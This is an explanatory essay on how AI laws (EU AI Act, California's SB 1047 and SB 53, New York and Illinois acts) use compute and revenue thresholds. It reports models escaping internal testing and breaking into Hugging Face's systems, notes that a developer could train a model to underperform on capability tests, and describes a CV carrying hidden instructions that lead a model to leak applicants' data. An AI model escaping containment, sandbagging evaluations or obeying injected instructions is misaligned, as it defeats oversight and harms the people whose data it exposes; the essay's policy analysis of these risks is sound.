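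The exemption is less secure when the converter and the ranker differ by only one instruction. A provider could add "note the strongest candidates" to the text it sends the model, and the converter would start to evaluate people. The provider would then have to comply with the high-risk rules, but the system's entry in the register would look the same until the provider corrected it. Checking what the program is able to do is therefore no longer enough. An inspector has to check what the provider asks it to do, which can change at any time.

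An employer can cause the same problem. If the converter has a chat window, a recruiter could ask it to choose the five best applicants. Article 25 of the act treats anyone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider, so the employer would take on the provider's duties, probably without realising it. As in New York, an outsider would find it hard to see that anything had changed.

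A model's capability also creates risks unrelated to hiring decisions. A CV can contain hidden instructions to send the other applicants' details to a stranger. A simple converter would copy those words into the new file, but a model with access to the employer's email might follow them. The high-risk rules require protection against such attacks but do not apply to an exempt tool. The model developer's duties for systemic risk include protecting the model itself, but this does not ensure that the start-up has limited what its converter can send.

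With some exceptions, the 2026 amendments make the European Union's AI Office solely responsible for supervising an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. When a start-up uses another company's model, national authorities generally supervise the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the converter leaks applicants' details, they may have to work together to find out whether the model, the instruction or the email access caused the leak.

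If the converter used an equally capable model trained with less compute than the EU's threshold, the tool would still be exempt, and the model's developer would normally have no systemic-risk duties.

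## 2024 to early 2025: the dispute over whether size measures danger

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which used the Biden order's threshold of 10^26 operations but imposed much heavier duties. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The bill became the centre of a dispute over whether the amount of compute used to train a model is a good guide to how dangerous it is.

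### How SB 1047 drew its line

The bill's early performance test compared a model with one trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Pistillo and colleagues point out that no known model had used that much compute, so developers had no benchmark scores to compare with their own.

In June, amendments replaced this test with the cost condition. The amended bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required the compute to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. "We're not looking to cover startups," Wiener explained, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

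Few start-ups could afford a training run of 10^26 operations in 2024. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler, put the cost at about $70 million. But if prices kept halving about every two years, the same run would cost about $35 million in 2026 and $17 million in 2028.

At $70 million for 10^26 operations, the cost condition was harder to meet than the compute condition from the start. A developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million, and by 2026 the same money would buy twice as much compute. Pistillo and colleagues also cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or more than a sixfold increase over two years. If both trends held, a model just under the cost threshold in 2026 would be about as capable as a 2024 model trained with 1.8 × 10^27 operations, 18 times the bill's compute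 threshold.

According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the state agency in charge could have updated the compute figures after 2027 but not the dollar amounts. Because a model had to meet both conditions, lowering the compute figure would not have extended the bill to any model that cost less than $100 million. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the amendment "severely weakens" the bill.

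Legislators also had to decide who was responsible when one company fine-tuned another's model. In the June version of the bill, a fine-tuned model counted as separate if fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute. A company might not know how much compute the original training had used. If it had taken 4 × 10^26 operations, the company could use almost 10^26 more and leave the first developer responsible. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a later version with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The final bill also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. At 2024 prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the cost condition would have made no difference until prices had halved.

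### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, some of them predicted to be at least as deadly as known agents. But SB 1047 could not have covered such tools just by lowering its compute threshold. More than 200 models, most of them harmless, had already been trained with more than 10^23 operations, and some specialised tools need less compute than that. Such tools need a separate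 threshold, like the one the Biden order set for biological models.

Newsom objected that the bill covered too few models. The natural remedy is to cover more, and his objection gives no reason to exempt the largest. But the veto left models of every size free of the bill's duties. Wiener said that companies building powerful AI now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. He was nearly right, since the Biden order required only reports.

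A false sense of security does harm if it stops people from doing something better, as a weak law might by persuading legislators that they had dealt with the problem. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi quotes Michael Cohen's reply that Newsom could have told Wiener during the drafting that the bill did not go far enough, or could have started with the bigger models and extended the law later. He also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said that treating the most expensive models differently keeps barriers low for small businesses. thezvi, a committed supporter of the bill, did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto at all. Weeks earlier the governor had worried about the bill's "chilling effect", which a broader bill would have made worse.

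Newsom's later conduct gives this suspicion some support. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which also left small models alone, with lighter duties for the models it covered. But he had asked experts for the California report in the meantime, so he may have changed his mind.

He also objected in his message that the bill covered too much, because it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. But the duties fell mainly on the developer that trained the model, and a shop that used it to answer customers' emails would not have had to write a safety protocol. A line based on use also does little against catastrophic misuse, because anyone who has a capable general-purpose model can use it for almost anything, and nobody can recall the copies once the developer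 has released it as a free download.

Newsom's point is stronger for other kinds of harm. Heim and Koessler agree that rules against discrimination in hiring or public services should depend mainly on how people use a system, even if the system took little compute to train.

### The case against counting operations

Much of the technical case against compute thresholds came from Cohere, a company that develops language models. In July 2024, Sara Hooker, who led its research arm, concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarised her essay for policymakers. Cohere had a stake in how governments regulate models, although no model then in use was known to meet the American threshold.

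Hooker's main evidence was that small models were overtaking large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard for freely available models, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credited cleaner data, distillation and better training methods, most of which add little to a model's compute count.

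These comparisons exaggerate the problem for compute thresholds because they rank models by parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but, by the usual formula, used only about five times as much training compute. Both models were trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. The comparisons show that a newer model can beat an older one that used several times as much compute, which matters for a fixed threshold, but not that small models were beating the best models of the day.

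A separate objection is that capability is a poor guide to risk. Two developers can use the same compute, but only one may train its model to refuse dangerous requests. The compute threshold treats both models alike. Cohere compares counting operations to judging electrical danger by wattage, when a refrigerator and a dangling live wire could have the same wattage.

Hooker also found the compute count badly defined. If a product passes each request through several models in turn, a law could count compute for only the largest model or for all of them combined. Using the total might put a harmless product over the threshold, while counting only the largest might miss what the models can do together. A single threshold also affects some kinds of model more than others. Developers generally need more compute for each language they add, so a model that serves many languages may cross the threshold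 without being any more dangerous than one that serves only English speakers.

These difficulties combined in the Biden order's lower threshold for biological models, which was 10^23 operations. The protein model xTrimoPGLM had already used six times that amount without posing any clearly greater risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of a model's training data. The model might still learn the biology, but only the general threshold, which was 1,000 times higher, would apply.

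Some critics worried about how developers would respond to thresholds. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued that thresholds give companies another reason to find ways to use less compute. *Beyond FLOPs*, written in 2026 by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, added that a developer might stop training just below the line and release a model that makes more errors than it would have with further training. Both effects are possible, but developers already had a strong reason to save compute because it was so expensive. A company spending $70 million on a training run would save $7 million by cutting its compute by a tenth, whatever the law required.

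Hooker recommended replacing the fixed number with a threshold that covers a top percentile of the models released each year, ranked by an index of several measures. This would keep up with progress without new legislation. But if developers released 200 models in a year and the law covered the top 5%, it would cover ten models whether all 200 were dangerous or none were. A developer also could not tell before training whether its model would be covered, since that would depend on what its competitors released.

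### What a filter has to get right

Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism and cite Hooker when they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. But they reply that Hooker misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, which only have to pick out the models worth examining. As a general rule, they argue, cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties.

Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, take the same view and explain why lawmakers could not simply test for dangerous abilities instead. Test questions can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer could train its model to do badly on these tests.

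When a law imposes only light duties, covering a system by mistake does little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a law that requires developers to register large models. If the threshold is badly placed, some companies will do more paperwork than lawmakers intended, but the government will still know much more about who is building what.

This is a good answer to over-inclusion but not to under-inclusion. If a filter stops too many models, officials can examine them and release the safe ones, but they normally don't examine the models it lets through. The defence therefore depends on the most dangerous models being among those trained with the most compute. That was a reasonable belief in 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* acknowledged that smaller models sometimes outperformed larger ones, but argued that the leading language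 models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

The defence also suits some laws better than others. The Biden order mainly required reports, which are a suitable requirement for a filter to trigger. SB 1047 required a safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down, which are expensive duties to base on a crude measure. The June version partly addressed this by letting a developer claim an exemption before training. The developer had to give reasonable assurance that its model would not have a hazardous capability, and certify the claim under penalty of perjury. The final bill dropped this exemption, so a developer could no longer avoid the duties by showing that its large model was harmless.

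Heim and Koessler expected that if compute stopped being a good indicator of risk, the change would be gradual. Two models released within the next few months made that look doubtful.

### Compute spent when a model is used

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. The company had used reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, to train the model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it replied. Its answers generally improved when it reasoned for longer.

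OpenAI's results on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad show that a model's score can rise with no increase in training compute. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking its most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

A model that uses 100 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it performs about 10^16, or 100 times as many. None of this computation counts towards a training threshold. But the reinforcement learning that taught o1 to reason happened before release, and the EU's broad definition of training compute includes it.

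Hooker had warned two months earlier that thresholds ignored compute spent at the time of use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that the whole approach could fail if people can make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it by letting it work longer. However, a model eventually stops improving as it works longer. Someone who gave a model like GPT-4 100,000 times its normal compute might waste most of it, and getting the model to improve further takes substantial research.

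Adding the compute a model uses when it runs to the legal count would create a new difficulty because that amount, unlike training compute, depends on the customer. If one customer asked for a two-line summary and another ran the same model for a week on a single problem, the model would be under the line for the first and over it for the second. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 operations and adding a lower one for some systems. That would be easier to apply, but lawmakers would have to decide which systems the lower threshold covers.

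No rule based on the compute spent running a model has followed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU act, the revoked Biden order and a non-statutory British code, and found that none attached any duty to that compute. The comparison leaves out American state laws, but SB 53's definition also counts only compute used for training and later modifications. The paper lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people run models, 15 of which already have supporting commercial technology. None would be adequate against a government determined to evade it, and monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking the size of a training run does.

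### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 as a free download. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The compute formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of the American one.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of Llama's training compute, and it came close to the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. SB 1047 would have exempted V3 on both compute and cost.

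The result also depends heavily on how a law counts operations. Multiplying by all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 operations and put V3 well above the EU's threshold, but most of those operations never took place. If a law counts only the operations a developer actually performed, a model with this design can be more capable than others with the same count.

A defender of thresholds could reply that V3 came close to the leading models some months after they appeared but did not overtake them. If new abilities appear first in the largest training runs, a threshold still gives officials an early look at them. Pistillo and colleagues similarly argue that careful work on the most advanced models can give people time to develop safety practices and defences before the same abilities spread.

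That time is useful only if someone uses it, and in V3's case there was little. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, one of the models that V3 approached, only seven months earlier. Examining GPT-4o early would also have put no duties on DeepSeek, whose model anyone could download and modify. The EU act at least allows the European Commission to designate a model below its threshold, while the Biden order had no equivalent for individual models.

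Lower thresholds would have caught V3. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain that a US Treasury rule restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies from 2 January 2025. It prohibited certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and required investors to notify the Treasury of certain deals above 10^23. V3 fell between the two figures. The government could therefore learn about an investment in such a model without banning it, which is close to the light first step that Heim and Koessler recommend. However, a threshold as low as 10^23 also catches hundreds of ordinary models.

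The models in this dispute are now two years old, and far more capable ones have replaced them. Using more compute when a model runs has become one of the main ways to make it more capable. Ansari also counts among these ways software that lets a model use tools and work as an agent, and compression that lets capable models run on ordinary computers. He argues that, together, these methods mean training compute does not determine capability at the frontier.

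The filter's defenders have also lost their main factual support, since Anthropic, one of the industry's largest developers, disclosed in 2026 that it had trained some general-purpose models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations. Newsom was right that a size threshold could miss important models, but he expected those models to be small and specialised.

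## 2025 to mid-2026: state laws combine compute with company size

The experts whom Newsom consulted after his veto published their report in June 2025. In its chapter on scope, Bommasani and colleagues sort the tests a law could apply to foundation models into four groups:

- facts about the developer, such as its revenue or number of employees
- the cost of building the model, in money, data, energy or compute
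- facts about the model, such as how well it finds security flaws in software
- the model's impact, such as how many businesses use it

By default, they advise choosing the test that matches the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. One worried about misuse can test what models are able to do, and one worried about disruption across society can count users.

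They found problems with all four. Tests of company size can miss a small firm with a powerful model, as DeepSeek showed, and can cover a large company in another industry that is only trying out AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may count as small if a law measures size by employees. Compute has the weaknesses that critics had already described, so lawmakers should not use it alone. Experts don't yet agree on which capability tests to trust, and a company that offers a model as a free download may not know how many people use it.

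The report's examples show that models trained with very different amounts of compute could already be considered frontier models. It lists eight "frontier models", in the ordinary sense of the phrase, as of March 2025, including Grok 3, which had crossed 10^26 operations, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. By the usual formula, Alibaba would have needed about 520 trillion training tokens to take a model of that size past 10^26 operations, 33 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

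### Covering the company or the model

The California report warned against general measures of company size, but a law can instead measure how much a company invests in AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment essay, offers sample wording that would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A supermarket chain with huge sales but a small AI team would be exempt.

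One of their reasons is that compute is becoming hard to count. Lawmakers have to decide whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data, and whether to count work twice when a training run fails and restarts. If a model keeps learning after release, its total compute may never stop growing. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

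Some risks also don't come from any single model. A spy could steal an unpublished training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's security systems. A developer might have one model that is good at carrying out long tasks but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Testing each model separately could miss what they can do together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker's later actions rarely make it more dangerous, but a bank's mistakes can make a safe deposit risky overnight. American law therefore mostly regulates drugs one product at a time, but imposes many duties on banks as institutions. A company-based law could require AI developers to report new capabilities at regular intervals, without anyone having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

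Three months earlier, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had argued for keeping compute in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of the California report. The Institute for Law & AI published the comments, but the views were Arnold and Bernardo's own. They argued that the most advanced models create special problems because of the models' characteristics, whoever builds them. They also argued that reasoning models had not made training compute irrelevant, because when two models can spend the same amount of compute on an answer, the one with more training compute tends to do better.

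They thought uncertainty about counting would rarely matter, because developers' totals usually differ from a threshold by a factor of about ten. This is reasonable for a model trained with 10^25 operations, which stays below a threshold of 10^26 under any sensible counting rule. But it doesn't address models that are clearly below the threshold and still among the most capable.

Company-based triggers have a similar weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread widely, a law covering only the biggest spenders will miss many of the companies that have them. They also accept that a law could combine both approaches, for example by using a compute threshold to decide which companies must manage risks across all their activities. California's legislature was by then considering a similar bill.

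### SB 53's two steps

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets two tests.

A company meets the compute test if it has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) count, a developer cannot avoid the test by switching to them. Later training counts too, so a model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold during reinforcement learning.

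A company that meets this test is a frontier developer from the start of the training run, so it cannot wait for the run to finish before complying.

Under the revenue test, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The law counts revenue from every kind of business. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a company cannot avoid the test by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales.

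| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each frontier model on release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments on release | No | Yes |
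| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |

A company can easily supply basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company.

The framework adds a test of capability by requiring each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the precautions it takes when a model reaches them. Compute therefore works partly as the filter that Pistillo and colleagues recommended, because crossing the compute threshold leads to closer examination. But the company chooses the risk thresholds and examines its own model, and no official decides whether the model is dangerous.

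### How the bill narrowed

In early July 2025, California's SB 53 had no revenue test and applied its full duties to anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month, noted the California report's warning against relying on compute alone. Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to also require annual revenue above $100 million, a figure Anthropic had mentioned in its own proposal for transparency rules.

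This was an odd remedy, because the same report had advised against general tests of company size and because the revenue test, like SB 1047's cost condition, could only narrow the law. It kept the law from covering start-ups unnecessarily, but it did not extend the law to capable models that needed less compute.

The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists further changes Wiener made to answer opponents. The revenue threshold rose to $500 million, but companies below it now had the lighter duties. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue therefore moved from the heavy duties to the lighter ones, while one with $50 million went from no duties to a few. The amendments also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.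 The committee describes that fine as applying to large frontier developers and mentions none for smaller ones.

Under the July version, a company that had trained one model above the compute line also had duties concerning its other foundation models. It could leave a model out of its safety protocol, but had to explain why the model posed no material catastrophic risk. The final law covers only models that are themselves above 10^26 operations, and merely encourages companies to report incidents involving the others. This change has since become more important. The July wording would have worked much better for regulating a company like Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models below the line, because a single larger model would have brought the rest under the law.

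The bill also lost its means of updating the line quickly. The July version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. If the Attorney General found that companies with fewer resources, or companies well behind the frontier, could cause a catastrophe, only the legislature could have extended the law to them. The September version replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

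This gave elected legislators control of the law's scope but made updates slower. Arnold and Bernardo had called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They knew that legislators feared giving agencies too much discretion, and suggested that the law state how far an update could go. The July version did roughly that. Under the final law, even if the department concluded in January that the threshold misses the most capable models, the threshold would stay the same until the legislature passed a bill and the governor signed it.

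Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and quoted the California report's remarks about DeepSeek. They had a point, since a company's revenue has no direct effect on what its model can do. But the revenue test didn't completely exempt small companies with very large models, and a company like DeepSeek would have escaped coverage mainly because of the compute test. Anthropic supported the bill and its lighter treatment of smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models.

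The legislature acknowledged in the act's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

### The yearly review

Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The review is meant to ensure that "frontier developer" applies to companies that are themselves at the frontier and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources.

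The department must also consider how easy the definitions are to apply. It should aim for simple tests that outsiders can verify and that let a company determine whether it is covered before it trains or deploys a model. Few laws address ease of application so explicitly. However, a test can meet one of these aims and fail another.

Early answers about whether a law covers a model are often hard to verify, because outsiders cannot check a developer's planned compute without access to the developer's or its supplier's records. Anyone can run a benchmark on a released model, but the result comes too late to affect training. Outsiders cannot run the benchmark if the company keeps the model for its own use.

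Like the percentile threshold that Hooker proposed, a threshold set relative to the best model would keep up with progress, but developers could not tell before training whether they were covered. They could not always tell afterwards either, because the best model might be one that a competitor had not released.

Simplicity can also conflict with accuracy. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggests that when a developer distils a large model into a small one, the department may need to count the large model's compute as well. If a developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the large model and 10^24 to distil it, the small model would be covered. This would keep developers from avoiding the law through distillation, but a company that distilled another developer's model might not know how much compute that model took.

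Revenue is the easiest of the existing tests to apply. A company can calculate its revenue for the previous year, and investors and tax authorities already have reasons to check the figure. But revenue is very weak evidence of whether the company's models are at the frontier.

The section doesn't formally rank these aims, but its wording suggests that the department should accept some inconvenience to keep the most capable models covered. Each definition should be updated "so that it applies to" the right models or companies, whereas the department should aim for earlier and simpler answers only "if possible". One way to do this would be to keep 10^26 as an automatic trigger and add a capability test for models below it, as the EU does. Most developers would still get an early answer, and only those with unusually capable models below the threshold would face uncertainty.

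The department must also follow any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow. Maldonado reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses California's wording. If Congress passed the bill, the department would have a reason to keep the present threshold even if it had become a poor guide to capability.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports a narrow law but expects the fixed number to need repeated updates.

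The California Department of Technology invited comments on all three definitions until the end of May 2026. The first set of recommendations is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports, under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Four invented developers

Four invented companies show how the law's definitions work, and where they become unclear.

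- An established laboratory trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It had $4 billion in revenue last year and spent $3 billion on AI research.
- A new laboratory trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It raised $5 billion from investors, none of whom controls it, and spent $2 billion on research last year. It sells nothing.
- A start-up with $20 million in revenue downloaded an open model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can obtain and modify. Another company had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train it. The start-up fine-tuned it with 10^23 more to help lawyers draft contracts.
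- A retailer with $40 billion in revenue fine-tuned the same open model with the same amount of compute to answer customers' questions.

The established laboratory is subject to every duty in the law. If it also releases a small model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, its framework does not have to cover that model.

The new laboratory has only the lighter duties, despite having billions of dollars to spend. If it uses its model internally and never releases it, it doesn't have to publish the basic facts. It also doesn't have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which are the law's main source of information about unreleased models. Officials might hear about the model only after a serious incident or from a whistleblower. The revenue test was meant to identify companies with ample resources, but a company can pay for a huge training run with investors'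 money long before it has customers. A test based on research spending would cover this laboratory.

The definition of a frontier model counts the compute used in both the original training and later fine-tuning, so the start-up's and the retailer's modified models are both frontier models. Curl takes this to mean that a company like Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, might technically qualify as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned one for customer service. On that reading, the start-up would have only the lighter duties. The retailer, whose chatbot helps people return shoes, would have all the duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

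But the act can also be read more narrowly, to count only the retailer's own computing power. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The retailer used only 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the required amount. If the law adds the original developer's compute to the retailer's total, the words about what the person has used have little effect. The narrower reading therefore seems better, and it fits the department's instruction to cover companies that are themselves at the frontier.

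The act has a loophole. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and hand it to a sister company, which could train it further with another 2 × 10^25. The result would be a frontier model, but neither company would have used 10^26 operations itself. The affiliates rule would not close the loophole, because it applies to revenue and not to compute. A court might treat the two companies as one, but the act doesn't provide for this.

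Curl worries more about companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. They could build products near the frontier on open models and have no duties if the law didn't count the compute used to train those models. He recommends counting all of a model's compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exempt the retailer and cover the software companies, though officials would have to decide what "substantial" means. Curl writes that the Department of Technology can make this change, but under section 22757.14 the department can only recommend it.

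His proposal also does not solve the problem of missing records. Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither a company that fine-tunes the model nor a regulator can calculate the total.

The EU addresses both problems with its one-third rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the open model in this example, that is 4 × 10^25 operations, 400 times what the start-up and the retailer each used. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model that poses systemic risk. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for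 its own modification.

| Invented developer | SB 53, counting all compute | SB 53, counting only its own | Model provider under the EU rules, if it releases in the EU | Covered by a $1 billion research-spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | All duties | All duties | Yes | Yes |
| New laboratory | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up | Lighter duties | None | No | No |
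| Retailer | All duties | None | No | No |

The one-third rule is easier to apply than California's definition, and it exempts ordinary businesses that adapt a model. The vetoed SB 1047 would have drawn a similar line, first at a quarter of the original compute and later at a fixed amount. The weakness of all these rules is that a small amount of training can make a model more dangerous, for instance by teaching it to comply with harmful requests. Someone who used 10^23 operations to do this to the open model would be exempt under the EU rule and under the narrower reading of California's law.

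The original developer might not be responsible for the altered version either. The business groups asked California to say explicitly that a developer's duties end when an unrelated company substantially modifies the model. The final act doesn't say so, but it requires a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", and a modified copy on someone else's computers may not count as one of them. Bommasani and colleagues had noted that lawmakers might need separate duties for companies that modify models. Holding each company responsible for its own changes would be sensible, but a compute threshold cannot identify which small changes are dangerous.

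The research-spending test gives the most reasonable results for these four companies, but it would misclassify some hypothetical ones, such as a company that spends $300 million a year and produces one of the world's best models.

### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's legislature passed its own law on advanced models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The act originally combined a similar compute threshold with a minimum training cost and also covered distilled models. According to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois used matching definitions in SB 315, which became law in July.

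| Law | Compute test | Money test | Distilled models | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | No separate rule | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, original version | Similar | Compute cost of $100 million | Covered | Replaced before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | No separate rule | January 2027 |
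| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | No separate rule | January 2027 |

The duties still differ by state. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California considered and dropped.

Shared definitions save developers from working out their status three times, and they avoid much of the patchwork that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared. But all three states' laws now have the same gaps. New York dropped the only provision in these laws that dealt directly with distillation. If California changes its definition after a yearly review, the other states will have to change theirs too or lose the benefit of a shared definition.

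Using the same numbers also means that crossing a threshold can bring duties in three states at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may exploit unclear counting rules to keep a model just below a compute line. Regulators would then have to investigate how companies train their models, at considerable expense and with little gain in safety.

A company with $2 billion in revenue takes on the full set of duties with its first model above 10^26 operations. Its incentive to stay below that threshold is probably modest. Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did, such as publishing safety frameworks and reports on their models. A company that has already written a framework saves little by keeping its next model below the threshold. The audits in Illinois may strengthen the incentive, since they will cost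 money every year.

The revenue threshold creates a different problem because it depends on revenue from the previous calendar year. Suppose a frontier developer earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027. It would have only the lighter duties throughout 2027, even as it gained millions of customers. The delay gives the company time to prepare, and it knows its status on the first day of the year. But AI companies can grow quickly, and one may release and replace several generations of models before the heavier duties begin.

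## July to November 2026: incidents in models that had not been released

A company can be fully covered by an AI law and still have few duties for its newest model, because many duties begin only when a model is released. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). None of these incidents triggered a disclosure duty under California's SB 53, and the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI chose to announce it.

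### Research, testing and defence

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development of any other system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Lawmakers wanted to respect the freedom of science and avoid hindering research, according to the act's explanatory text.

A laboratory might train 200 small models to compare designs and then delete 199 of them, and writing safety documents for the deleted models would protect nobody.

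The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which can harm people outside the laboratory. That limit suits planned trials, such as trying out a delivery robot on a city street, but works badly when a system escapes from a laboratory test, because the developer never intended to run a real-world trial.

The act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does so because the EU's treaties leave national security to member governments and because, according to the explanatory text, international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force, not because these systems are low-risk. A company that sells the same image-analysis system to an army and a police force must still follow the act, because the system's purpose is not exclusively military.

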